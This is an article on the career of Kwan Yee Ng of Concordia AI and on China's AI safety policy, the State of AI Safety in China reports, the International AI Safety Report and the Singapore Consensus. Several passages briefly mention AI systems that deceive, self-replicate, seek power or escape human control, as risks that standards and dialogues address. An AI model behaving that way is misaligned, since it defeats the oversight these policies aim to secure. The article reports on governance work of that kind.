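# Kwan Yee Ng: career and work in AI safety and governance

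## Education and research posts before Concordia AI

Kwan Yee Ng has a background in international relations and did research at Oxford and at Peking University before she joined Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation with offices in Beijing and Singapore. She works there on international AI governance. People outside China know her mainly for explaining Chinese AI safety policy in English-language reports, talks and podcasts. She has also helped to write international reviews of AI risk, including the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.

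In a 2024 Carnegie Council podcast, *The State of AI Safety in China*, Wendell Wallach asked Ng what would most surprise Western listeners. She said that in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, some influential voices had presented AI as a zero-sum competition between China and some Western countries, and had argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them. She wanted to know how far that was true. People were still making similar assumptions in October 2025, when Nathan Labenz introduced *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia AI's founder on his podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He described policy discussions at a conference in Berkeley where people, some of them technical staff at leading AI developers, took it for granted that China would never slow down. Labenz thought such assumptions were shaping American policy and company strategy. Testing them requires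 an account of what Chinese regulators, companies and scientists do, and Ng has co-written such accounts.

AI safety, a recurring term in Ng's work, is research and practice that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. The Chinese term, 人工智能安全, also covers AI security, the protection of AI systems against attack, as Ng, Jason Zhou and Brian Tse point out in Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Always translating it as "safety" therefore exaggerates the concern about catastrophic accidents in Chinese policy, while always using "security" hides that concern where it exists. Where the meaning is ambiguous, the report uses "AI safety/security".

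AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In May 2024, Ng and her co-authors gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples and already excluded GPT-3. In their report, they also applied the term to some narrow systems in dangerous fields, such as models for bioengineering.

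Track II dialogues are policy talks between experts from different countries who do not formally represent their governments. In Track 1.5 dialogues, officials also take part. Concordia AI counted eight such dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to early 2024, only two of which dealt mainly with frontier AI safety. Most participants were foreign policy and military specialists, with fewer scientists, so a degree in international relations is an ordinary qualification in this field.

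### Concordia AI

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI (安远AI) and is its chief executive. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he moved into AI safety and governance, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian Tse* (2025). In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said he started in AI at a deep-learning hardware venture at Tsinghua University about ten years earlier. He then became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research centre that began at Oxford, and around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. Back in Beijing, he helped the Beijing Academy of AI, a research laboratory, draw up ethics principles. He said he founded Concordia AI "around that time", without giving a year, to connect the places he had worked in.

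Concordia AI is legally a certified social enterprise, roughly a business with a social purpose. In 2024 it described itself as the only social enterprise in its field in China and said it was based in Beijing. The Singapore office appears in descriptions from autumn 2025, such as the event page for Concordia AI's *AI Governance in Singapore*, and in GovAI's *Brian Tse*.

In a short disclosure in the 2024 report, Concordia AI states that no government or political group funds it or has a tie to it, but that it has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It presents the fees as a potential conflict of interest and adds that none of this business had to do with the report. The disclosure omits the companies' names, the sums and who pays for the rest of the work. The fees are relevant wherever Concordia AI assesses the safety practices of Chinese companies.

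Concordia AI is independent of government money, but it still has ties to government. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that his staff sit on national standard-setting committees and advise government bodies. Concordia AI also held the post of deputy chief expert on the safety committee of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body that four central government departments oversee. Ng and her co-authors argue that this position lets them see things that outsiders would miss. That is probably right, but it also gives them something to lose if they criticize harshly.

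Concordia AI's work has shifted over the years. In 2024 it listed three areas: advice on AI safety and governance in China, the growth of technical safety research there, and international cooperation. For technical safety research, it had run a fellowship on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and co-hosted a day-long forum at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference in June 2023. By late 2025 Tse put standards and policy first and direct work with AI companies second. Concordia AI had just written a framework with Shanghai AI Lab, a large research laboratory, for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. It now also tests models. In the summer of 2026 it announced the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

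Ng works on the international side, where much of the work, such as arranging closed meetings, leaves little public record. In December 2024, for example, Concordia AI and the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body for AI testing, held a closed workshop on how to test AI systems for safety, with more than twenty specialists from over six countries. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, so the published summary doesn't attribute remarks to individuals.

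### Degrees in London and Beijing

The fullest account of Ng's education is a short profile, *Kwan Yee Ng*, on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where she is a research affiliate. She took her first degree, in international relations, at the London School of Economics (LSE), and has a master's from Peking University, where she was a Yenching Scholar.

Yenching Scholars are students of the Yenching Academy, a college of Peking University that offers a funded master's programme in China studies, largely to graduates from abroad. They study the country through a discipline such as politics, law, economics or history. Ng's biographies do not identify her discipline or thesis, and they give no years for either degree. The Academy admitted its first students in 2015, so she cannot have started before then.

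### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

Ng was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute after, or possibly before, her master's degree at Peking University. Her biographies place the fellowship before her work with Wang Jisi in Beijing, but do not show whether it came before or after the degree.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, and it closed in April 2024. According to its *FHI Final Report*, the institute brought together researchers from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and other disciplines. They studied the long-term future of humanity, particularly events that might end it or permanently ruin its prospects. Advanced AI was one of their main concerns well before governments began to worry about it, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide audience.

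Researchers at the institute worked on subjects as different as moral philosophy, technical AI safety, the risk of engineered pandemics and AI governance. The AI governance group grew into the Centre for the Governance of AI, which made Tse an affiliate. One of its researchers, Jeffrey Ding, published a long study of China's AI strategy in 2018. None of Ng's biographies identifies her topic, her supervisor or a publication from the fellowship, so her later work is not enough to place her in the governance group. The biographies also don't connect her time at Oxford with Tse's.

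### Research with Wang Jisi in Beijing

After Oxford, Ng worked with Professor Wang Jisi at Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies. Pekingnology's *Between Trust and Tension*, an introduction to one of Wang's speeches, describes him as "China's leading America watcher". According to World Policy Conference's *Jisi Wang*, he taught international politics at Peking University from 1983 to 1991, then directed the Institute of American Studies at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences until 2005, and was dean of Peking University's School of International Studies from 2005 to 2013. He also sat on the Foreign Policy Advisory Committee of China's Foreign Ministry from 2008 to 2016.

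The Institute of International and Strategic Studies at Peking University has close ties to Chinese officials. Its *2019 Review · Plans for 2020* lists Wang as president and Dai Bingguo, once China's most senior diplomat, as honorary president. The council included a former deputy director of the Central Foreign Affairs Office who was also an air force lieutenant general, a former head of the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations, and a former chairman of the state oil company China Petrochemical. It is unknown whether Ng was there in 2019, but the list gives an idea of the setting, in which foreign policy scholars work alongside people who have helped make that policy.

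Georgetown University's *Jisi Wang* lists Wang's fields as American foreign policy, China's foreign relations, Asian security and global politics. Ng's research with him probably fell within these fields and may not have involved AI. Wang also regularly takes part in exchanges between Chinese and American scholars and co-convenes a research group on managing strategic competition. These exchanges are similar in form to the Track II dialogues Ng later worked on, but the similarity is not evidence that she organised any dialogue for him.

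Ng's profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says she "worked with" Wang. Her biography at DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, says she "conducted research with" him, and the Bush China Foundation's *Kwan Yee Ng* mentions "numerous research projects". The last two make clear that the work was research, but neither names a project or paper, or gives her job title.

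These accounts don't contradict each other, but some leave out details. DigiChina and the Bush China Foundation omit the LSE degree, while Wallach's introduction for the Carnegie Council mentions both universities but neither research post. The three written profiles share whole phrases in the same order and very likely come from one text that Ng or her employer supplied, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent accounts would be. All three also give an outdated title, senior program manager, which she held in April 2025 according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Kwan Yee Ng* (2025). The event page from that autumn lists her as Head of International AI Governance.

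### The first dated work

The earliest firm date in Ng's AI career is 2022. That year jskatt, a user of an online forum, asked in *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?* who in China was working on alignment and how others could help. Ng replied as a research analyst at Concordia and quoted from a talk she had given that February at a conference of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a student and faculty group. Her biographies describe the posts at Oxford and with Wang as earlier employment, so both had probably ended by then.

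Ng argued in the talk that Chinese researchers and "policy stakeholders" were taking a growing interest in AI safety. Her main evidence was a 2021 article by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Huang and Gao both sat on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy. In the article, they and their colleagues summarised possible approaches to alignment from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, admitted that AGI safety received relatively little attention in China, and recommended studying the international debate more closely. Ng also mentioned that Huang and the chairperson of the Beijing Academy of AI had endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, a book on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

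This evidence concerns only a handful of eminent scientists. It shows that the ideas had reached people with access to policymakers, but not that policy had changed. Ng said that despite the prominent support, many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness (keeping a system reliable under unusual or hostile inputs) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) rather than on questions closer to alignment, such as how to specify a system's goals.

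Two years later, she and her co-authors at Concordia AI found that alignment had become the most common subject in Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, and that interpretability was scarce. The results differ from the earlier ones partly because the later count excluded research on smaller models, where much of the interpretability work takes place.

Ng also wrote in her forum reply that Concordia had just finished what she called the first lecture series on AI alignment in China, with speakers such as Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Max Tegmark. To publicise the series, Concordia had translated some alignment texts into Chinese. The reports for which foreign readers know Ng instead present Chinese ideas in English.

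Her reasons for moving from international relations to AI do not appear in any of the biographies. Ng (2024) opened her October 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, by giving only her name and employer before turning to policy.

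## Explaining China's AI safety policy, 2023 to 2024

### Joining Concordia AI

None of Ng's biographies gives the date she joined Concordia AI. She was working there as a research analyst by 2022, when she answered the forum question. By December 2023 she was a senior program manager, according to the programme of HKU Law's *Regulating Generative Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2023), which also gives her Chinese name, 吳君儀. She spoke at the conference on a panel about international cooperation and standard-setting, alongside a Huawei expert on AI governance, a law professor from Kyoto University and Tse.

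According to her profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in that post she managed Concordia AI's engagement with the United Nations, the global AI safety summits and Track II dialogues, and published research on AI safety in China. Only the research can be examined directly, because records of the other work show what Concordia AI did as an organisation but rarely who did it.

Wallach said on the Carnegie Council podcast that Tse belonged to the consultative network of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, Concordia AI was one of several non-governmental Chinese institutions at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Tse called for international red lines in safety testing. Participants in the same session discussed the interim version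 of the international scientific report on AI safety, and Concordia AI's account of the session mentions Ng as one of the report's writers.

In their May 2024 report, Ng and her co-authors drew attention to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of Track II meetings that Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others convened. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western participants agreed on five things AI systems must not do: copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, help people develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or deceive. Concordia AI co-hosted a Track II workshop on AI-driven crises alongside the Munich Security Conference in early 2026, according to its *AI Safety in China #26*. Ng's role in the dialogues and the workshop is unknown.

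### An English version of a draft AI law

Ng and her colleague Jason Zhou edited DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), an English version of a model AI law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank. The government had announced plans for a national AI law in June 2023, and the scholars wanted to influence it, though their text had no official standing. DigiChina published the English version as a guest translation without checking its accuracy, so Concordia AI's team was responsible for any mistakes.

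The draft mainly promoted AI innovation, but some of its provisions dealt with loss of control. Companies would need a government permit for AI products on a "negative list" of risky uses. To get one, they would have to show that they had staff who understood human supervision and technical measures to keep the system controllable. Developers of foundation models (large models on which others build) would also face a yearly report by an independent body made up mostly of outsiders. The first issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, goes through these provisions article by article. In *Forum*, DigiChina's own discussion of the draft, Webster wrote the introduction and Zhou wrote Concordia AI's commentary, while Ng's part was the translation.

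### The State of AI Safety in China reports

Concordia AI released the first *State of AI Safety in China*, a report of about 160 pages, on 23 October 2023. Tse shared it with other participants at the Bletchley summit about a week later. Its main argument about policy was that China already had powerful tools for regulating AI and could use them against frontier risks, though it wasn't doing so.

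Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote the second edition, which came out on 14 May 2024. Concordia AI published further editions in 2025 and 2026, and Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad announced the latest in its newsletter in July 2026. Ng's authorship of the 2024 edition does not show that she wrote the others.

The 2024 edition has 107 slides on technical research, international and domestic governance, company practice, and the opinions of experts and the public. It covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, but excludes autonomous weapons and most of AI security, such as the protection of model weights from theft.

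For the research chapter, they collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. They included only papers on frontier models, meaning mostly large models or models for scientific research. They found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the last six months and 6 a month over the seven months before that, or roughly 130 in total.

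To find the main research groups, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three names on each paper, where the senior researchers guiding a project usually appear. A group qualified if one of these people had at least three papers in the dataset. Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. The 2023 edition listed thirteen but used a much lower threshold, so the drop doesn't mean that interest had fallen.

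The rise in papers is convincing evidence of activity, but the evidence for quality is weaker. Eight of the eleven groups had a leading safety researcher with a top-conference paper award or nomination, or a place in a Stanford ranking of highly cited scientists. The authors inferred that the safety work was probably good too, but admitted that the measures were incomplete and told readers to judge the papers for themselves. People earn those honours over a whole career, and often for work on other subjects. The counts also do not show whether safety was taking up a larger share of Chinese AI research, which was itself growing. The number of safety papers continued to grow, and Concordia AI's database showed 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*.

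The chapters on government and industry are less encouraging than the figures on research. Zhou, Ng and Tse found that national leaders were promoting both faster development and stronger safety, "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". China had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in the previous six months. Shanghai AI Lab, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek had described how they aligned new models with human intentions and prevented toxic content, but had done little about more dangerous capabilities. When an executive at Ant Group, a financial technology company, claimed that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics, they pointed out that nobody outside the company could verify this. In the only new opinion poll they found, 63% of respondents agreed that AI might lead to "loss of control", but they noted that over two-thirds of the sample were under 35 and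 that the meaning of the phrase was unclear.

Concordia AI briefed more than a dozen organisations, including the Brookings Institution, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute, on the first report.

### Sixth Tone and the Carnegie Council podcast

Sixth Tone, a state-owned English-language outlet in Shanghai, drew on the first report's findings and quoted Ng in its 2024 article *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future*. She thought there was already "a level of agreement" between Chinese and foreign scientists that the risks of AGI needed attention. She added, "Probably the most important next step is concrete action to mitigate risks."

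Ng called the talks on AI that China and the United States had agreed to in November 2023 a "great window of opportunity" for AI developers and safety experts from the two countries to communicate. The talks could aim for agreement on technical matters such as standards for watermarking AI-generated content, or let each side learn from the other about outside testing and auditing of large models. OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive that same month, which she thought raised questions about whether powerful companies could govern themselves.

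The two governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. By February 2026, however, a senior Chinese scholar of international relations was calling for official dialogue to be revived, according to Concordia AI. The governments launched an AI dialogue in May 2026.

The Carnegie Council podcast appeared on 9 May 2024, five days before the second report. In the published summary, the Carnegie Council claims that AI safety and governance is "much more advanced in China than is generally appreciated". Ng described the belief that China would not act, then asked how much China cares about frontier risks and whether it will take meaningful action on them. Based on the evidence, these two questions have different answers.

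### The October 2024 talk

Ng's clearest short account of her policy views is *AI Policy in China*, a talk she gave for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. She arranged Chinese policy in layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. Most of what she said can now be checked against later events.

She began with three sets of binding rules, on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (deepfakes) and generative AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led most of this work, and Ng said its concerns so far had been social stability and data security. The regulator was then in no hurry to add more rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law in late 2025 added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements (Concordia AI, *AI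 Safety in China #23*). In 2026, however, China adopted binding rules on AI companions, which forbid companies to offer minors virtual partners or family members (Concordia AI, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). These rules fit the pattern Ng described, in which binding law deals with social harms.

#### Could the algorithm registry cover biological weapons?

Developers in China must file certain algorithms and AI services in a government algorithm registry. To file a generative AI service, they must assess its safety, and today that assessment is mostly about content. Ng argued that if regulators came to worry that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, they could plausibly tell developers to test for that too and include the results in the same filing. China would not need a new law or agency, because developers already follow the filing procedure.

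Concordia AI had also suggested, in its first newsletter, that the registry and security assessments might help manage extreme risks, and Jeffrey Ding, who studies China's AI strategy, told Sixth Tone that regulators could use the registry for AGI. Ng's version is useful because it specifies the step at which the change would happen.

It has two weaknesses. First, it lacks concrete tests for dangerous capabilities. In February 2024 TC260, the committee that writes many of China's AI safety standards, issued the technical document that developers largely follow in their self-assessments. The document sets a concrete test for training data, in which developers check at least 4,000 samples and 96% must comply. It also advises developers to watch for deception, self-replication, self-modification and help with cyber, biological or chemical weapons, but, as Ng acknowledged, it had no concrete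 testing requirements for these. Second, the 2023 rules on generative AI appear to exempt research that is not open to the public, and possibly a company's internal use. If so, a developer could train a dangerous model and use it in-house without filing anything.

Regulators have since moved closer to the concern she imagined, but mandatory testing has lagged behind. China's first national standards on AI security, finalised in 2025, covered current harms but not emerging frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank that tests AI models, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of that year covered only part of the new list. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that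 China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. This meets the condition in Ng's argument, but the warning does not make testing mandatory.

#### The national law and the Third Plenum

Ng was cautious about the planned national AI law. Two groups of scholars had written drafts. She had helped translate one group's draft, and Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law led the other group. Both groups wanted special requirements for AI systems above a certain size and exemptions for open-source AI. But a senior official of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, had suggested applying existing rules flexibly and trying out local policies before passing a national law. Ng took this as a sign that policymakers might proceed step by step.

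That was a good reading, since legislative plans in 2025 gave no sign of urgency about passing a law, and in spring 2026 it was still unclear whether or when a comprehensive law would appear. The scholars continued their work. Both groups wrote about extreme risks that spring, and the Academy's team proposed that developers of foundation models monitor and prepare for catastrophes caused by loss of control. In October 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter was still covering expert drafts.

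In July 2024, the Communist Party's leadership held the Third Plenum, a meeting that set the government's broad direction. Its resolution called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. The official study materials, which Xi Jinping co-edited, treated AI safety, like biological security and natural disasters, as a matter of public safety and national security. They also mentioned the EU's AI legislation and the AI safety summits with approval. In the talk, Ng called this "one of the strongest public signals" of concern among top leaders, but said it was not yet clear how the government would implement the resolution.

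The most visible result so far is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it the country's "self-described counterpart" to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Many observers had expected the plenum to lead to a body that tests models domestically, but Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, described the association as a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad. In October 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese.

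#### Standards and local policies

Ng described mixed signals on long-term risks from TC260, a standards committee. It mentioned them in its February 2024 document, dropped them from the first draft of a national standard in May, and discussed them at length in its AI Safety Governance Framework that autumn. She left open whether the final standards would include them.

The 2025 standards did not cover these risks, but TC260 kept raising them in its frameworks. The second version came out in September 2025, and Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw it as showing growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. A third version followed by September 2026. In March 2026, TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, who called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance"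 at its first meeting. The group's priorities for that year included the safety of AI agents and technical guardrails, but no separate item on biological or chemical misuse. Ng was right to distinguish TC260's frameworks, which set out what its experts worry about, from the standards, which specify what companies should test.

She ended the talk with local government. Six provincial-level jurisdictions, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, had policies on AGI or large models. These policies mainly promoted the technology but included some provisions on ethics and safety testing. Since China often tests policies locally first, she thought they might foreshadow national ones. This part of the talk has the least evidence to confirm it, because the later national measures on frontier risk came from central bodies and there is no clear sign that they grew out of provincial trials.

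### How seriously does China take the risks?

Elmgren and two colleagues base the main objection to a favourable view of China on how companies behave. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, including thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. By October 2025, according to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled these commitments. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed a similar domestic pledge in December 2024, but DeepSeek was missing when the industry renewed it the following summer. Elmgren and colleagues concluded that China treats frontier safety as secondary to development and growth.

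Official priorities are consistent with this. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape human control. But the think tank ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was unlikely in the near term.

Compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy everywhere, so the companies' record is little evidence about China in particular, but poor compliance elsewhere does not show that China meets the standard. Another defence relies on statements by China's leaders. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that China would not engage in reckless competition, and compared AI without safety to a car on a motorway without working brakes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026)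 collects more such statements, including Premier Li Qiang's call for a global framework for AI governance "as soon as possible". MIRI, an American institute that advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has a reason to look for willing partners. The statements show that Chinese leaders do not ignore AI safety, but they are easy to make and can serve diplomatic ends.

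Conduct is better evidence, and on conduct the case for China improved after the objection appeared. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) addressed the risks of advanced models whose weights anyone can download. Five of the contributors worked at Concordia AI and three at Z.AI, the developer formerly called Zhipu AI, which had signed the Seoul commitments. Ng was not a contributor. The framework came out in November 2026, almost two years after the deadline the signatories had accepted, and Concordia AI can hardly judge it neutrally, having helped to write it. Even so, outsiders can now check a leading Chinese developer's behaviour against its published framework.

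So far, there is strong evidence for Ng's case that people in China are concerned about AI safety, but much weaker evidence that they are acting on it. She acknowledged this to Sixth Tone in January 2024, when she named concrete action as the next step. Z.AI's staged release of its GLM-5.3 model in September 2026 may be an example of such action, although companies also stage releases for commercial reasons.

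## International reports and a wider role, 2024 to 2026

Ng wrote about Chinese policy with one or two colleagues at a time. The international reports she worked on from 2024 have dozens of contributors, so readers can't tell which parts she wrote. Her credit in each report is often the only evidence of what she did.

### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments agreed to support a shared scientific review of advanced AI. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 and listed 16 people in its writing group. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 and listed 28, and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026 and listed 24. Ng was one of only four people in the group all three times,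 along with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, Stephen Casper of MIT and Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute.

The writers produce early drafts, and outside specialists comment on them. A consolidated draft then goes to senior scientists, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writing team decides which comments to accept, so governments can influence the report but cannot veto it. Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the report. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat.

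By 2026 the team had more layers, with two lead writers, three chapter leads and four core writers working alongside the writing group. Members of the writing group probably wrote individual sections. The University of Cambridge (2026), for instance, announced that its doctoral student Tiancheng Hu had co-written the section on current capabilities. No public source identifies Ng's passages in any edition. Her background suggests she worked on the parts about governance, but that is only a guess. The report makes no policy recommendations, and under its disclaimer the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual writer, so it would be wrong to quote it as Ng's opinion, even on China.

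Ng and Leila Khalatbari of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology were the only writers who worked at Chinese institutions in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 Ng was the only one. She did not represent the Chinese government, which had its own nominee on the advisory panel. The countries listed in 2026 include China but not the United States, which had nominated a panel member for the first two versions. That counts against the assumption that China is the reluctant party in AI safety, though nominating one expert takes a government very little effort.

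The report's scope narrowed in 2026. The 2025 edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage, market concentration and the gap in AI research between countries. For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues concentrated on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, to complement a new United Nations scientific panel on AI rather than duplicate it. They still covered misuse, malfunctions, loss of control and effects on jobs, and added sections on human autonomy and on society's resilience to AI failures. The narrower report better matches the frontier risks that Ng follows in China, but is less useful to anyone mainly worried about bias or privacy.

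A central theme of the 2026 edition is the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Policymakers may commit to measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for firm evidence.

The report can go out of date before it is published. Writing on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out the following month, OpenAI published results showing that its o3 model did much better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note warning readers that AI had become more capable since the report was written.

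Later in 2025 the team published two shorter updates between editions. The *First Key Update* covered capabilities and risks, and it is unconfirmed whether Ng contributed to it. The *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management. Ng is not among its contributors, probably only because a small core team wrote it. Nine of its 13 writers were the lead writers, chapter leads and core writers of the coming edition.

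### AI safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), published in March 2025, discusses whether the economic idea of a public good could help governments deal with advanced AI. Ng was the fourth of 16 authors, and Tse was the sixth.

A public good is something nobody can be prevented from using, and one party's use of it does not reduce another's. Street lighting is an example. Because people benefit whether or not they pay, each has a reason to leave the cost to others, and too little of the good gets produced. Countries face the same problem with global public goods, and there is no world government to collect the money.

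Suppose a developer invents a test of whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, and publishes the method. So far the test is a public good. Any other company can use it without using it up, and if it keeps a dangerous model off the market, people everywhere are safer, including those whose governments paid nothing towards it.

The actual test questions are different because, if they are public, developers can train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and a good score no longer means much. Attackers might also learn something from them. Their owner therefore has good reason to share them only with trusted partners. This makes them what economists call a club good, something many can use but its owner can withhold. A company can also keep an effective safeguard to itself. Public money can pay for the parts of AI safety that anyone may use, but secret tests also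 need agreements on who gets access.

Blomquist and colleagues looked for lessons in climate change, nuclear safety and global health. Climate change is the standard case of free-riding, because every country gains when another cuts its emissions. Agreements therefore tend to achieve too little unless members can check on one another and have some reason to comply. An AI agreement would need a way to verify what developers do, which is harder than measuring emissions because the relevant work happens inside private companies.

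Nuclear safety depends heavily on the worst performer. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 spread fallout across Europe and damaged the industry far beyond the Soviet Union. Plant operators from many countries, including Cold War opponents, then founded an association to review one another's safety practices. AI developers have a similar interest in avoiding a disaster at a competitor. But they compete much more directly than nuclear plants in different countries do, and an inspector might learn valuable trade secrets.

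Global health also raises the problem of fairness. A disease that survives in one country can spread to others again, so rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for vaccination elsewhere. But countries that share information want something in return. In 2007 Indonesia withheld bird flu samples from the World Health Organization because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Countries without large AI companies could also hesitate to report incidents or adopt safety rules if they get little access to the technology.

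The authors worked at institutions including Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They included Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, whose account of Chinese policy supports Ng's on several points. Singer later joined the 2026 writing group of the International AI Safety Report. Few people explain Chinese AI policy in English, and those who agree have often already worked together.

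### The Singapore Consensus

The *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a report on global priorities for AI safety research, also discusses research that competitors can share without putting themselves at too great a disadvantage, which it calls "areas of mutual interest". It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information. The 2026 edition repeats the argument and cites a 2025 work by Blomquist and colleagues, very likely the paper Ng co-wrote.

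The first edition resulted from a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A planning committee of eight scientists prepared a draft, and the participants commented on it in writing and in person. Ng was listed as an "individual contributor", a credit given to participants generally. It shows that she took part and could comment on the draft, but not that she wrote any of it.

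She had much more to do with the second edition, which followed a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026 and came out in July. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) lists her as one of seven writing coordinators and one of seven members of the secretariat. Only Erica Liaw of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency, also held both roles. The coordinators' main task was presumably to turn several rounds of comments into a text most participants could accept, while the secretariat probably organised the meeting and handled the paperwork. Three of the coordinators, Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, were also lead writers. Ng was not, so she probably had less influence on the text than they did.

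Galeev also works at Concordia AI. Tse sat on the steering committee, and their colleague Jonathan Lee was in the secretariat with Ng. Only IMDA had more people in these roles. Concordia AI, which had earlier supplied two of more than 100 contributors, was now helping to run the process.

The 2026 contributors included employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The 2025 contributors included people from Chinese universities and research laboratories, but nobody from those four Chinese companies. This is some evidence that Chinese industry has become more interested in AI safety, but everyone contributed in a personal capacity, and the report places no obligations on any company.

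#### From three research areas to four

The 2025 agenda had three areas. Risk assessment means measuring how likely and how severe a harm would be, and whether it crosses a threshold that calls for action. Development means specifying how a system should behave, building it, and verifying that it meets the specification, all before release. Control means monitoring a system after release and intervening when something goes wrong.

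Tegmark and colleagues had treated societal resilience as a small part of control. In 2026 it became a fourth area, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention often fails. Resilience research aims to limit the resulting damage. For example, researchers could find faster ways to repair vulnerable software in critical infrastructure to defend against AI-assisted hacking. Suppliers could screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that someone who got dangerous advice from a model would still struggle to obtain the materials for a biological attack. Companies and governments could also share reports of serious incidents.

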